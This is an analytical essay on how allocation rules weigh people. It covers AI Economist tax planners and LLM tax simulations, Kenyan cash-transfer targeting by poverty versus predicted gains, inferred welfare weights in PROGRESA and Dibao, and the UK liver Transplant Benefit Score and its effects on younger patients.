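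Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the learning. The workers first trained for 50 million steps without taxes, while the penalty for effort rose gradually. They then trained for another billion steps with taxes, while the maximum tax rate also rose gradually. At first the planner's rates were mostly random, so the workers experienced many tax systems before the planner began to improve its own. Without this preparation, workers could lose so much through effort and tax that they learned to do nothing.

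### Two objectives that favour the poor

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two different scores. They call the first one utilitarian, but it is not the plain sum. It weights each worker's utility by the inverse of that worker's income before tax:

W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ωₙuₙ, with each ω proportional to 1 / income

A worker with a quarter of another's income gets four times the weight. An extra coin also gives the poorer worker more utility, about twice as much at η = ½ if the two workers' coin holdings differ in the same proportion as their incomes. With the weights held fixed, an extra coin for the poorer worker therefore adds about eight times as much to the weighted score as one for the richer worker, compared with about twice as much under the unweighted sum. A good result on the weighted score is no evidence that maximizing the unweighted sum would protect the poor.

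The paper's methods section bases the weights on the coins a worker holds instead of pretax income. Either way, the weights shift as workers get richer, which can make the score fall when nobody loses. Suppose two workers have 100 and 400 coins. At η = ½, ignoring effort, their score is 22. If the richer worker's holdings rise to 1,600, the score drops to about 21.5, because that worker's high utility now has a much smaller weight. The variance penalty in the first section had the same fault.

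The weights also don't depend on why a worker's income is low. A worker who lacks skill and one who prefers to rest get the same priority if they earn the same amount. In *Social Preferences*, Stantcheva (2022) similarly criticizes the standard approach to optimal taxation because it cannot distinguish income people earned from income they owe to luck.

The second score is equality multiplied by productivity, which is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, and runs from 0 if one worker has everything to 1 if all have the same. If the three people in the first section had coins in place of welfare, the score would be 12 at the start, 9 under policy X and 17 under policy Y, so policy X, which has the highest total, would score lowest. *Tax Salience* (2026), a work of economic theory, ranks tax rates in much the same way, by equality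 times average income.

This score strongly favours the poor. Multiplying out the formula for four workers shows that an extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest, 1.33 if it goes to the next poorest, 0.67 for the third, and nothing for the richest, provided their order stays the same. The score doesn't count effort, so two tax systems can score equally well even if people work much harder under one of them.

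### Results against the formula

Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in a simpler economy, where the Saez formula should be right. Each of 100 workers chose once how much to work, and nobody traded. The planner's tax rates were almost the same as the formula's, and there was no statistically significant difference in welfare. In the economy with trade, the planner did better than the formula on both scores.

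| Number of workers | Gain in income-weighted utility | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Four | over 8% | over 12% |
| Ten | over 2% | 8.6% |

Zheng and colleagues chose the elasticity that gave the formula its best score in this comparison. A standard estimate from the simulated incomes and tax rates was about 0.87, but after also trying a wide range of other values, they used about 3. With G at 0.2 and a at 2, this change would cut the recommended rate from 31% to 12%.

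On four other maps, which gave different workers access to wood, the planner again had the highest average scores. In one case, its lead in equality times productivity over a version of the US federal income tax was not significant.

The planner's schedule for four workers put the highest marginal rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on income from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The schedule was therefore neither progressive, with rates that rise with income, nor regressive, with rates that fall. The US tax is progressive, and the Saez formula gave a regressive schedule in this economy.

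Zheng and colleagues say that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of these rates. One likely advantage of a high middle rate is that it collects money from everyone above that bracket without reducing what they keep from building another house. A 60% tax on income between 39 and 160 coins takes about 73 coins from a worker who earns 400. If the rate above 160 is low, that worker still keeps most of the income from another house. Workers who earn between 39 and 160 coins have less reason to earn more.

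Most of the extra redistribution came from the most skilled worker, whose transfers to the others were 46% larger than under the other tax systems. The least skilled workers earned 9% more from trading, and income equality was at least 9% higher.

High earners reduced their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10% on all other income. A worker who earns 160 in each of two years pays 128.8 in total. A worker who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 80.4, because everything above 160 is taxed at 10%. The saving reduces the revenue that everyone shares. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, since the workers cannot hide income. It did not occur under the US tax, where uneven earnings push more money into high brackets. The planner's system lost revenue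 to gaming but still collected more than any of the others.

### How a tax on the top earner reaches the bottom

In the economy with four workers, the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins directly affects only the most skilled worker. But when that rate rises, the two least skilled workers earn less. They make their living by selling wood and stone, and the most skilled worker buys less of both, which lowers the volume of trade and the average price.

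An invented example shows how this can happen. A builder receives 30 coins for a house and pays 5 for the wood and 5 for the stone, which leaves 20 before tax. The builder will do the work only if at least 10 coins are left after tax. At a tax rate of 20%, the builder keeps 16 coins and builds. At 60%, the builder would keep only 8 and stops. The builder will start again if the materials cost 5 in total, because 40% of the remaining 25 is 10. The two sellers then receive half as much as before, although their own tax rates haven't changed.

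The sellers also get a share of the extra revenue, so lower earnings don't necessarily leave them worse off. In the example, the tax on each house rises from 4 coins to 15. Splitting the extra 11 coins among four workers gives each 2.75 per house, slightly more than the 2.50 each seller loses. But if the higher tax also cuts construction from ten houses to nine, each seller is 3.75 coins worse off, ignoring any tax on the sellers' own income. Whether the sellers gain or lose depends on how much the top earner cuts back and on who receives the revenue.

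In economics, the incidence of a tax refers to who ultimately bears it. The Saez formula doesn't fully capture incidence because its elasticity describes only how people respond to their own tax rates. Zheng and colleagues identify interactions between workers as a key reason the formula needed an elasticity of 3 to perform well. The planner's low rates between 160 and 510 coins fit the same explanation, since they let the top earner keep buying materials. Trade was higher under the planner's system than under any other.

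Such a small economy probably exaggerates the effect. Gatherers who sell mainly to one builder cannot replace those sales when that builder cuts back, whereas a real supplier may find another customer.

### Limits of the simulation

Zheng and colleagues state that their conclusions "are not meant to be applied in the real world". They adjusted the workers' skills and effort costs so that incomes roughly resembled those in the United States in 2018, but the simulated economy otherwise has little connection to real data. It has only a few workers, who act rationally and have simple preferences. The best tax schedule also changed with the map, and on some maps the rates on high incomes depended on whether the two most skilled workers had access to wood. A government could not copy the rates without knowing which features of its own economy matter.

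The paper also warns that someone could manipulate a more realistic version to increase inequality and present the outcome as an AI system's finding. Data that underrepresent some communities or types of work could also bias the recommended taxes, even if no one intended it.

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that money is built into the design, because the simulation itself pays coins for houses. It also notes that all the workers share one set of learned parameters, so no worker can learn a useful skill before a competitor does. This removes one of the ways real people fall behind.

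The choice to divide revenue equally also affects who loses. In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes*, Dizaji modified the simulation to give the revenue to workers with higher incomes. On a map where each resource lay in an isolated band, everyone's income fell to zero in three of four runs. Equality was still higher there than on a map with evenly spread resources, because the workers were equally poor. Dizaji ran each setting only once, so the difference between the maps is uncertain.

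### Language models as taxpayers and planners

Two projects replaced the trained workers and planner with language models, which respond to written descriptions of their situation. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with skills drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Both return the tax revenue in equal shares, as the AI Economist does.

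| | AI Economist | LLM Economist | TaxAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 4 or 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Planner's goal | Income-weighted utility, or equality × productivity | Income-weighted utility | The society it considers best |
| Result against Saez | Higher | Lower in the detailed results | Higher in the long run |

In the LLM Economist, each worker has a written biography and chooses how many hours to work. The planner sees the results of past tax rates and proposes new ones. In one version, a language model judges from each worker's biography whether they are satisfied with their taxes, and dissatisfied workers lose utility. For example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 was satisfied because they kept 68% of the next dollar they earned, above their target of 65%. A rate one bracket out of line with a worker's wishes halves their utility.

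With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's rates raised the welfare score by 93% compared with actual US rates, while a schedule based on Saez's approach raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also scored higher in a second version with three brackets and no penalty for dissatisfaction. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the planner improves on Saez, and Kleiner, one of its co-authors, makes the same claim in a thesis on the method. The detailed results don't support that claim, but they show that the planner came fairly close, even though the Saez schedules had the advantage of starting from the planner's own solution.

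The planner flattened the first four brackets and lowered the top rate by five percentage points, while the Saez schedule raised the rate on incomes between about $192,000 and $244,000. Karten and colleagues attribute the planner's flatter rates to differences in welfare weights between workers. But the paper reports the same weights, the inverse of income, for both versions of the simulation. The versions differ in the workers' utility and the number of brackets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the weights. The effect is clearer in the earlier table of Saez rates, where raising the value of a rich person's dollar from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the best rate from 44% to 29%.

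The dissatisfaction penalty may have mattered more. Entrepreneurs became dissatisfied when they worked more than 50 hours a week and reached higher tax rates, while teachers accepted a wide range. The penalty gives the planner an incentive to lower taxes for people who object to them strongly, at the expense of people who object less. The inverse-income weights weaken that incentive when the objectors are rich.

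Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third had about 25% less utility than they did. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's policy.

The LLM Economist simulates more taxpayers than the AI Economist, but its workers don't trade. Each worker's income is their skill multiplied by their hours, so a tax that makes the top earner work less can't reduce demand for anyone else's labour. In the AI Economist, taxes on the rich affected the poor through that demand.

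### A planner without a stated objective

The planner in TaxAgent receives the households' incomes and wealth, its past tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality. It is told to build the society it considers best. Wang and colleagues see this as a way to avoid rigid assumptions about welfare. But the planner's choices still give some people more weight than others, and nobody has written those weights down.

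Wang and colleagues scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity, which they measured as households' average wealth. The planner had no clear advantage over the Saez formula or US tax rates in the first 40 months, but it had the highest score over the last 40. It prioritized equality but accepted less of it when productivity fell sharply. In an example from the paper, it had raised the top rate from 37% to 45% and left the bottom rate at 10%. The Saez formula kept inflation lowest, but its tax schedule was again regressive, which Wang and colleagues blame for its weaker long-term results.

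Redistribution reduces total productivity in the AI Economist, where the untaxed economy was the most productive, but appears to increase it in TaxAgent, where the untaxed economy was the least productive. The two projects measure productivity differently, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how the simulated people behave. TaxAgent's households decide each month how much to work and spend, and their spending affects prices and wages. If assumptions like these are wrong, a planner's advice about who should pay may be wrong too.

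*Position* (2026), which argues that machine-learning researchers should study AI's effects on work, warns that simulated behaviour can reflect the language model's biases instead of the population. Researchers could check for this by comparing simulations with real tax changes. *S²-MAS* (2026) moves towards such a comparison by simulating how 1,060 urban Chinese households would divide extra income between spending and savings after a 2018 reform. The reform let workers deduct 5,000 yuan a month from their taxable wages, up from 3,500.

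Population size is becoming less of an obstacle. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) can train an economy of 200,000 independently learning households in a single run. It does not design taxes, but adding a tax planner to an economy of that size, with many builders and many gatherers, would show whether the spillover persists when sellers can choose their customers.

Taxes can also affect people under another government. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, simulate governments that compete for investment. Capital moves from places with above-average capital taxes to places with below-average ones. Each government maximizes the logarithm of its own output multiplied by equality among its own households, so the score of a government that attracts capital does not count households abroad that lose work or income as a result. With two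 governments, the new learning method produced 4.1% more output on average than a standard one and reduced income inequality by 5%. Those averages could improve even if one population gained at the other's expense.

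## Cash transfers in Kenya: the poorest or those who gain most

The simulated tax planners returned their revenue to everyone in equal shares. Most aid programmes have too little money to help everyone, so they usually start with the households they predict to be poorest. To produce the largest total benefit, they would instead start with the households they predict will gain most. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, compared these two rankings using a randomized cash programme in Kenya. Largely different people ranked highest on each, and the researchers concluded that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the decision-maker is "extremely redistributive".

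### Predicting poverty and predicting gains

Governments of poor countries rarely know what each household earns or spends. Many use a proxy means test, which estimates living standards from facts that are easier to check, such as a household's size, its livestock and whether it owns a television. Officials survey a sample of households in detail, work out how these facts relate to spending, and apply the resulting formula to everyone else.

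Ranking by gains requires an estimate of the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average difference the money makes to households with a given set of characteristics x:

τ(x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among households with characteristics x

Y(1) is a household's outcome, such as yearly consumption, if it gets the money, and Y(0) is its outcome if it doesn't. Nobody can observe both for the same household, so researchers compare similar households with and without the money. If the effect, Y(1) − Y(0), were the same for every household, a programme could choose the poorest without reducing the total gain.

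Suppose a widow living alone consumes $500 a year, and a transfer would raise this by $250. A family of five consumes $900 per person, and the same transfer would raise the family's total by $400, or $80 each. The family gains more in dollars, although the widow is poorer. With logarithmic utility, the family's combined gain is still slightly larger, at 0.43 against 0.41. If the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.5, the widow's gain is larger.

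### A thousand dollars for every thatched house

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, ran the programme in Siaya County in rural western Kenya. The study covered 653 villages of about 100 households each. A household was eligible if its home had a thatched roof instead of a metal one, and 35% to 40% of homes did. The researchers randomly chose which villages would take part, and GiveDirectly paid every eligible household in those villages 87,000 Kenyan shillings by mobile phone, in three instalments over eight months. The total was worth $1,000 at the exchange rate, or $1,871 after adjusting for Kenya's lower prices, and equalled three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending.

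The detailed figures here come from the working paper by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), as revised that December. It analyses 4,749 eligible households, about half of them in villages that received no transfers. Interviewers visited them before the payments, and again 9 to 31 months after payments in their village began or would have begun. The main outcomes were consumption, assets and income.

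The researchers had committed to the targeting question in *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*, a plan that Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues registered in 2017. They departed from the plan by choosing the 16 household characteristics by hand, but automatic selection gave similar results. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board.

### How a random forest estimates who gains more

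Haushofer and colleagues estimated the gains with a generalized random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree starts with a random part of the data and splits the households into two groups by a yes-or-no question, such as whether they have more than four members. The program estimates the effect of the money in each group by comparing households that received it with households that didn't, and picks a question for which the two effects differ widely. It then splits each group again until the groups are small.

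Some of the differences a tree finds may be due to chance. To reduce this risk, the method uses some households to choose the questions and others to estimate the effects, and it averages over many trees. For each household, the program counts how often every other household lands in the same final group, and gives more weight to those that do so more often. The estimated effect is the weighted average outcome of the households that got the money minus that of the households that didn't.

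A second forest predicted how much each household would have per person without a transfer. The researchers trained both forests on four-fifths of the data, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated the process with 150 random divisions of the data. They also averaged the predictions over 21 months, since a household's poverty and its gains can change.

The researchers then identified the half of households with the lowest predicted living standards and the half with the largest predicted gains. They used the forests only to sort the households. To measure each half's actual gains, they compared its treated and untreated households directly, because extreme predictions are often partly due to chance.

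### How far the two groups overlap

The table gives the results in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. The researchers formed the groups separately for each outcome.

| | Consumption | Assets | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person without a transfer, poorest half | $503 | $53 | $170 |
| Per person without a transfer, most affected half | $911 | $336 | $323 |
| Gain per household, poorest half | $247 | $154 | $79 |
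| Gain per household, most affected half | $405 | $188 | $94 |
| Share of the poorest half who are also in the most affected half | 26% | 26% | 45% |

If poverty and gains were unrelated, the last row would show 50%. For consumption, only about 13% of all households were in both the poorest half and the most affected half. Another 37% were only in the poorest half, and 37% were only in the most affected half.

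Choosing the poorest half instead of the most affected half would give up 39% of the gain in consumption, 18% of the gain in assets and 16% of the gain in income. The losses would be 20%, 15% and 7% compared with drawing lots among the eligible households.

The first version of the working paper, from June 2022, used outcomes at the final survey, while the revision averages them over time. The change made little difference. The poorest half consumed 43% less than the most affected half in the first version and 45% less in the revision. The most affected half gained 67% more than the poorest half in the first version and 64% more in the revision.

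### Who misses out under each rule

Household size was the strongest predictor of both poverty and gains from a transfer. In these villages, larger households consumed more per person than smaller ones and also gained more. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a household with several adults can spare one for a risky but profitable venture.

A programme that chose recipients by gains would therefore pass over many small households, including those of widows and elderly people, who are very poor but can do less with the money. Larger families with middle-aged heads and several working-age adults would miss out if it chose by poverty instead. These families are also poor, though less so by local standards. The half of households that gained most consumed about $2.50 per person a day, compared with about $1.40 for the poorest half.

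Some households lose because of prediction errors. In the untreated villages, the half of households that the forest predicted to be poorest included only 63% of those whose consumption turned out to be below the median. A lottery would have included 50%. Even a programme that targeted only poverty would miss more than a third of the poorer households.

### How redistributive the planner must be

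To compare the rules, Haushofer and colleagues passed each person's predicted consumption, assets or income, y, through the curve

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

and added up the results for all members of all households. They preferred this to Atkinson's formula, which can't handle the few predictions that were negative. At α = 0 the score is the plain sum. As α rises, an extra dollar for a poorer person counts for more.

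The same curve can describe one person's attitude to risk, which makes α easier to interpret. At α = 0.001, roughly the value found in experiments in Nairobi, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth the same as a guaranteed $49. At α = 0.015, it is worth only $33. The figures below show the share of recipients who come from the poorest half if the planner can choose any half of the households.

| α | Value of the coin toss | Consumption | Assets | Income |
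|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 26% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.001 | $49 | 29% | 35% | 48% |
| 0.0075 | $41 | 35% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.015 | $33 | 36% | 51% | 59% |

A planner who must choose between the poorest half and the most affected half prefers the most affected half at low values of α, and switches to the poorest half at an α of about 0.012 for consumption and between 0.010 and 0.012 for assets and income.

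How extreme this is depends on whether the formula uses yearly or monthly consumption. For small changes, α multiplied by a person's consumption gives the elasticity used in the taxi example. With yearly consumption, which averages $729 per person, the elasticity at the turning point is nearly 9, far above the Treasury's 1.0. With monthly consumption, it is only about 0.7. The shares in the table fit smaller consumption figures better than yearly ones. With yearly figures and an α of 0.015, a dollar for someone on $503 would count about 450 times as much as a dollar for someone on $911. A planner using those weights would choose almost nobody outside the poorest half, but 64% of the recipients in the table come from outside it.

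The group averages also suggest that a planner may not need an extreme preference for redistribution to favour the poorest half. The most affected half gained 1.64 times as much consumption as the poorest half. But with logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth 1.81 times as much to someone on $503 as to someone on $911, which outweighs the poorest half's smaller gain. The two rules would be equal at an elasticity of marginal utility of about 0.83. This check is crude because it ignores differences within each half and treats every gain as small. Still, it casts some doubt on the claim that only an extremely redistributive planner would choose by poverty alone. The claim that the best rule would use both predictions is more secure.

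### Which gains count, and for how long

The results for food depend on whether researchers count gains per person or per household. An index based on how often people skipped meals or otherwise lacked food showed equal gains for the poorest half and the most affected half. When the researchers measured the household's total food consumption, the most affected half gained about twice as much as the poorest half. They prefer the total because every household received the same sum, which leaves less for each member of a large family. The total suits a planner who adds up benefits across people, but one who wants to relieve the deepest hunger would care more about how much each person's situation improves.

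A gain in consumption could also overstate the gain in welfare if people worked much harder to get it. The researchers found no significant difference between the two halves in how the money changed working hours, or in how much they gave or lent to others.

The relationship between poverty and gains stayed much the same throughout the 21 months, although the average effects shrank somewhat. The study can't show what happens over a longer period. The case for choosing the larger families gets stronger if their investments keep producing returns, and weaker if those gains fade or if better-fed children in the poorest households later earn more.

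### How certain the predictions are

The measured difference in consumption gains, nearly $160, is imprecise. The researchers' preferred method gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from $268 in favor of the most affected half to $31 in favor of the poorest half. The intervals for assets and income also include zero. In a separate test, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that every household's consumption rose by the same amount, but they could not reject the same hypothesis for assets or income.

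Simpler methods can be badly misleading. For the table below, the researchers used three methods to choose recipients for a mildly redistributive planner (α = 0.001), then compared the predicted gain in consumption with the measured gain.

| Method | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | $325 | $443 |
| LASSO | $498 | $355 |
| Ordinary regression | $816 | $354 |

The two simpler methods selected poorer households and greatly overestimated what those households would gain. A planner who relied on them would have seen little conflict between helping the poorest and achieving the largest effect.

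*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues more generally that the effect of help is much harder to estimate than the risk a person faces without it. An official can check a prediction of poverty by visiting the household, but nobody can check a single household's predicted gain. A family wrongly rejected for its low predicted gain therefore has little basis for an appeal.

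### Effects on neighbours

The transfers also helped people who didn't receive them. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, as recipients spent money at other people's farms and businesses. This complicates the ranking because whole villages received cash together. A shopkeeper may have gained by investing the transfer, or because the neighbours had more to spend. If the gain came from the neighbours' spending, moving the shopkeeper up the list would add nothing.

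Haushofer and colleagues looked for such differences among ineligible households in villages that received money, and among eligible households in other villages near many recipients. They found no reliable pattern, though there was some sign of one in the incomes of ineligible households. Both tests are indirect, and the sample of ineligible households was about half as large. The experiment was also too small to show which households' spending helps their neighbours most. If widows buy more from nearby farms than large families do, for example, ranking households by their own gains would undervalue transfers to widows.

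### When poverty itself keeps the gain small

A small predicted gain means that one payment is expected to do little for a household in its present circumstances. A widow who is the only adult in her household may be unable to start a business, and the same lack of help may be why she is poor. The researchers warn that choosing recipients by predicted gain could deepen existing inequalities, because groups that face discrimination may also find it harder to benefit from aid.

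They suggest giving cash to those who can use it best while other programmes remove the barriers that hold back the poorest. That would answer the objection only if those other programmes existed and reached the people the cash programme rejected. As with the compensation test, nothing guarantees that the losers will get this help. Larger or longer-lasting payments might also change who gains most, but we can't learn that from a one-off transfer of a fixed amount.

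### Working out whose welfare a programme values

Programmes seldom publish welfare weights, but their choices may imply some. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to infer them. They assume that a programme ranks households by

welfare weight × (fixed value of the transfer + value of its predicted effects)

A programme that prioritises people who gain no more than others acts as if it gives them a higher weight. But if those people gain much more than others, the programme could prioritise them even while giving them an equal or lower weight.

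The method first estimates each household's gains and then finds the weights that best fit the ranking. To separate the two, Björkegren and colleagues need some characteristics that affect gains but not weights. They assume, for example, that officials cared how many women aged 20 to 34 lived in a household only to the extent that this changed the effect of the money. If officials cared for any other reason, the method could mistake a preference for certain households for a preference for certain effects.

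Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month if their children attended school and saw a doctor. Officials had introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages before 186 others, which let researchers estimate its effects. The analysis covers 7,767 households with both school-age and younger children.

PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones. But these households also gained more consumption, and once the researchers accounted for this, the implied weight on them was about 17% lower than on others. A programme that weighted all households equally would have ranked indigenous households even higher than PROGRESA did. Poorer, larger and less educated households got higher weights.

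The result for indigenous households depends on the researchers' use of the logarithm of consumption. When they counted every peso equally instead, the implied weight on indigenous households was higher than on others, but by less than their place in the ranking would suggest. The choice of measure also complicates any comparison with Kenya, where Haushofer and colleagues ranked gains in dollars. A fixed sum of money is a larger percentage of a poor household's budget, so a ranking by percentage gains would favour the poor more.

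In 2023 Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents how a programme should set priorities. The median answers implied giving indigenous households about 6.5% more weight than others, close to the weight implied by the scoring rule that PROGRESA adopted in 2003. Residents also placed more value on children's health than the original ranking implied. PROGRESA's official aims included both health and schooling, but in the main estimates the two together explained less than 1% of the value implied by the ranking. The estimates for both outcomes are imprecise.

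Inferred weights describe values that would explain a ranking, but officials may not have held those values. Officials designed PROGRESA's original ranking before the experiment had measured anyone's gains, and they might have chosen differently had they known the results.

In *Who Is Prioritized?*, Liu, Ling and Lin (2026) applied the method to Dibao, China's minimum-income programme. They studied 3,102 households that were not receiving Dibao in 2017, of which 265 were receiving it two years later. Removing predicted gains in food consumption and education spending from the model reduced its improvement in fit by about 4%. Preventing the model from favouring lower incomes reduced that improvement by about a third, even after the other factors had adjusted.

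Dibao therefore seems to follow current hardship far more than expected gains. However, Liu and colleagues predicted the gains from the same seven household characteristics that determine the weights, so they could separate the gains from the weights only by assuming a particular shape for the formula. Dibao's rules also require officials to check income and assets. Officials had no forecast of what each household would gain, so their choices can't show how they would have weighed a large gain against greater need.

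## Liver transplants in Britain: ranking patients by years gained

Few donated livers can be divided between patients, whereas an aid programme can pay smaller sums to more people. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, 781 people were on the UK's liver transplant list on 31 March 2025. Since March 2018 the body has ranked most of the adults on the list by how much longer each is predicted to live if given the liver on offer. The British scheme has used predicted gain to decide who gets an organ, whereas the Kenyan researchers only compared it with need on paper.

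### How the score works

Before 2018, a liver went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, and doctors there chose a patient mainly by need. In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant set up a group to find a better rule. The group wanted to minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the scheme's designers compared the options. They built one statistical model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant. They then replayed the allocation of livers to a separate set of past patients, ranking them by either prediction alone or by the difference between the two. The difference gave the best results and became the Transplant Benefit Score:

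score = expected days alive with the offered liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years, so neither can exceed about 1,826 days. A day on which the patient has a 90% chance of being alive counts as 0.9 of a day. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, which the hospital can decline.

NHS Blood and Transplant's policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score. They include both people's ages, the patient's blood tests and, for liver cancer, the number and size of the tumours. The computer recalculates the scores for every liver because the same patient may do better with one than with another.

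Not every liver is allocated by score. Patients who would die very soon without a transplant come first, followed by several small groups, including children with a particular liver tumour. A lottery then sends 90% of the remaining livers to the list ranked by score. The other 10% go to people with "variant syndromes", which the British Liver Trust describes as problems that still require a transplant but have lower priority. These patients are ranked by how long they have waited.

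The score also applies only to livers from donors declared dead by brain-death criteria. If a donor died because their heart stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, which picks the patient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that about 2,400 of the 6,600 transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025 followed an offer to a patient ranked by score.

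### What the five-year limit leaves out

Suppose that one liver is available for two patients, and that we know exactly how long each would live.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 40 years | 12 years |
| Lifetime gain | 37 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years (the score) | 2 years | 4 years |

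The older patient has the higher score and gets the liver. Both patients would live through the five years with a transplant, so the score depends only on how soon each would die without one. It doesn't count the 35 years the younger patient would live after that, or the older patient's seven. If no other liver arrives, the two patients live 15 more years in total, compared with 41 if the younger one had received the transplant.

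Extending the limit to ten years would not change the order, because the scores would be 7 and 9. The younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 14 years.

However, the younger patient can wait longer. If a second suitable liver arrives after two years, treating the older patient first saves both, whereas treating the younger one first means the older one dies before it arrives. Putting the older patient first therefore does harm only if the younger one's turn does not come in time, which can happen if patients with higher scores keep joining the list. About 70% of people who join the non-emergency list for a liver alone receive a transplant within two years.

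### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that patients survived longer after joining the list. The table combines yearly figures from the longer, ninety-month review for adults who joined the non-emergency list. Each year starts on 20 March.

| Joined the list | Transplanted within one year | Died or left because they got worse, within one year | Died or left because they got worse, within two years |
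|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–17, before the scheme | 67% | 10.9% | 12.9% (2014–16 only) |
| 2018–20 | 72% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| 2020–21 | 61% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| 2021–23 | 59% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| 2023–24 | 61% | 8.1% | 12.5% (first six months only) |

So the early evaluation covered the scheme's best years. Except in the first year of the pandemic, fewer patients have died or deteriorated within a year of joining the waiting list than before 2018. But for recent patients, most of that improvement has disappeared by the end of the second year.

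A shortage of livers may explain this. Surgeons performed 1,017 transplants from deceased donors in the year before the scheme and an average of about 880 a year afterwards, while the number of people joining the list hardly changed. More patients are therefore still waiting after a year, and some of them die in the second year. With fewer livers, the old rule might also have led to more deaths than it did before 2018, so comparing the two periods directly probably understates what the scheme achieved. The replay by Allen and colleagues is better evidence about the scheme's rule, because it tested each option on the same patients.

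The scheme could also have done harm by giving livers to people who did badly after a transplant, but NHS Blood and Transplant found no significant change in survival one year after the operation.

### Longer waits for younger patients

In August 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer for a transplant than patients over 60. TechInformed, citing the BBC, says that before the scheme patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than the over-60s, and that the gap has since grown to more than 200 days. This gap may be larger than the 156 days reported elsewhere because it covers a narrower age group. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible.

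Liver specialists Attia, Rowe and Harrison had already criticized the scheme and called for more transparency in a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. In 2024 the group published a larger study of how the score treats age. They used the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, along with synthetic data, to calculate the scores that patients of different ages would get. The table gives the median scores.

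| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

UKELD is a British measure of how advanced liver disease is, and a patient normally needs a score of at least 49 to join the transplant list. The two age groups were equally ill by this measure, but the older group's benefit scores were nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. With a transplant, both groups were expected to live through most of the five years, so the benefit score worked much as it did in the two-patient example.

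Some older patients with a UKELD below 49 could score highly enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were. That may be true of offers made through the score, but these patients could still get a liver as an emergency case or from a centre that chose them.

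The essay also discusses a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a transplant. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of the score, according to Narayanan and colleagues, who nevertheless accept that the algorithm saves more lives than the system it replaced.

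Younger patients may have lost more in time and health than in extra deaths. According to the Edinburgh group, the scheme moved livers from younger patients to older ones and made death rates roughly equal across ages. But a long wait can badly harm people who survive it. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes someone who waited more than three years for a transplant at 39. By the second year, this patient was too ill to work or do much besides nap on the sofa. Other patients reported suicidal thoughts. The score counts days alive, so a day of such illness counts as much as a day in good health.

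### The aim, the time limit and the model

A rule that maximized total years of life over whole lifetimes would favour many younger patients, because they have more years to gain, and would often rank older patients last. Maximizing a sum therefore does not in itself disadvantage the young, though it always puts someone last. The designers also wanted to minimize deaths on the waiting list, which favours people close to death regardless of how long they would live after a transplant.

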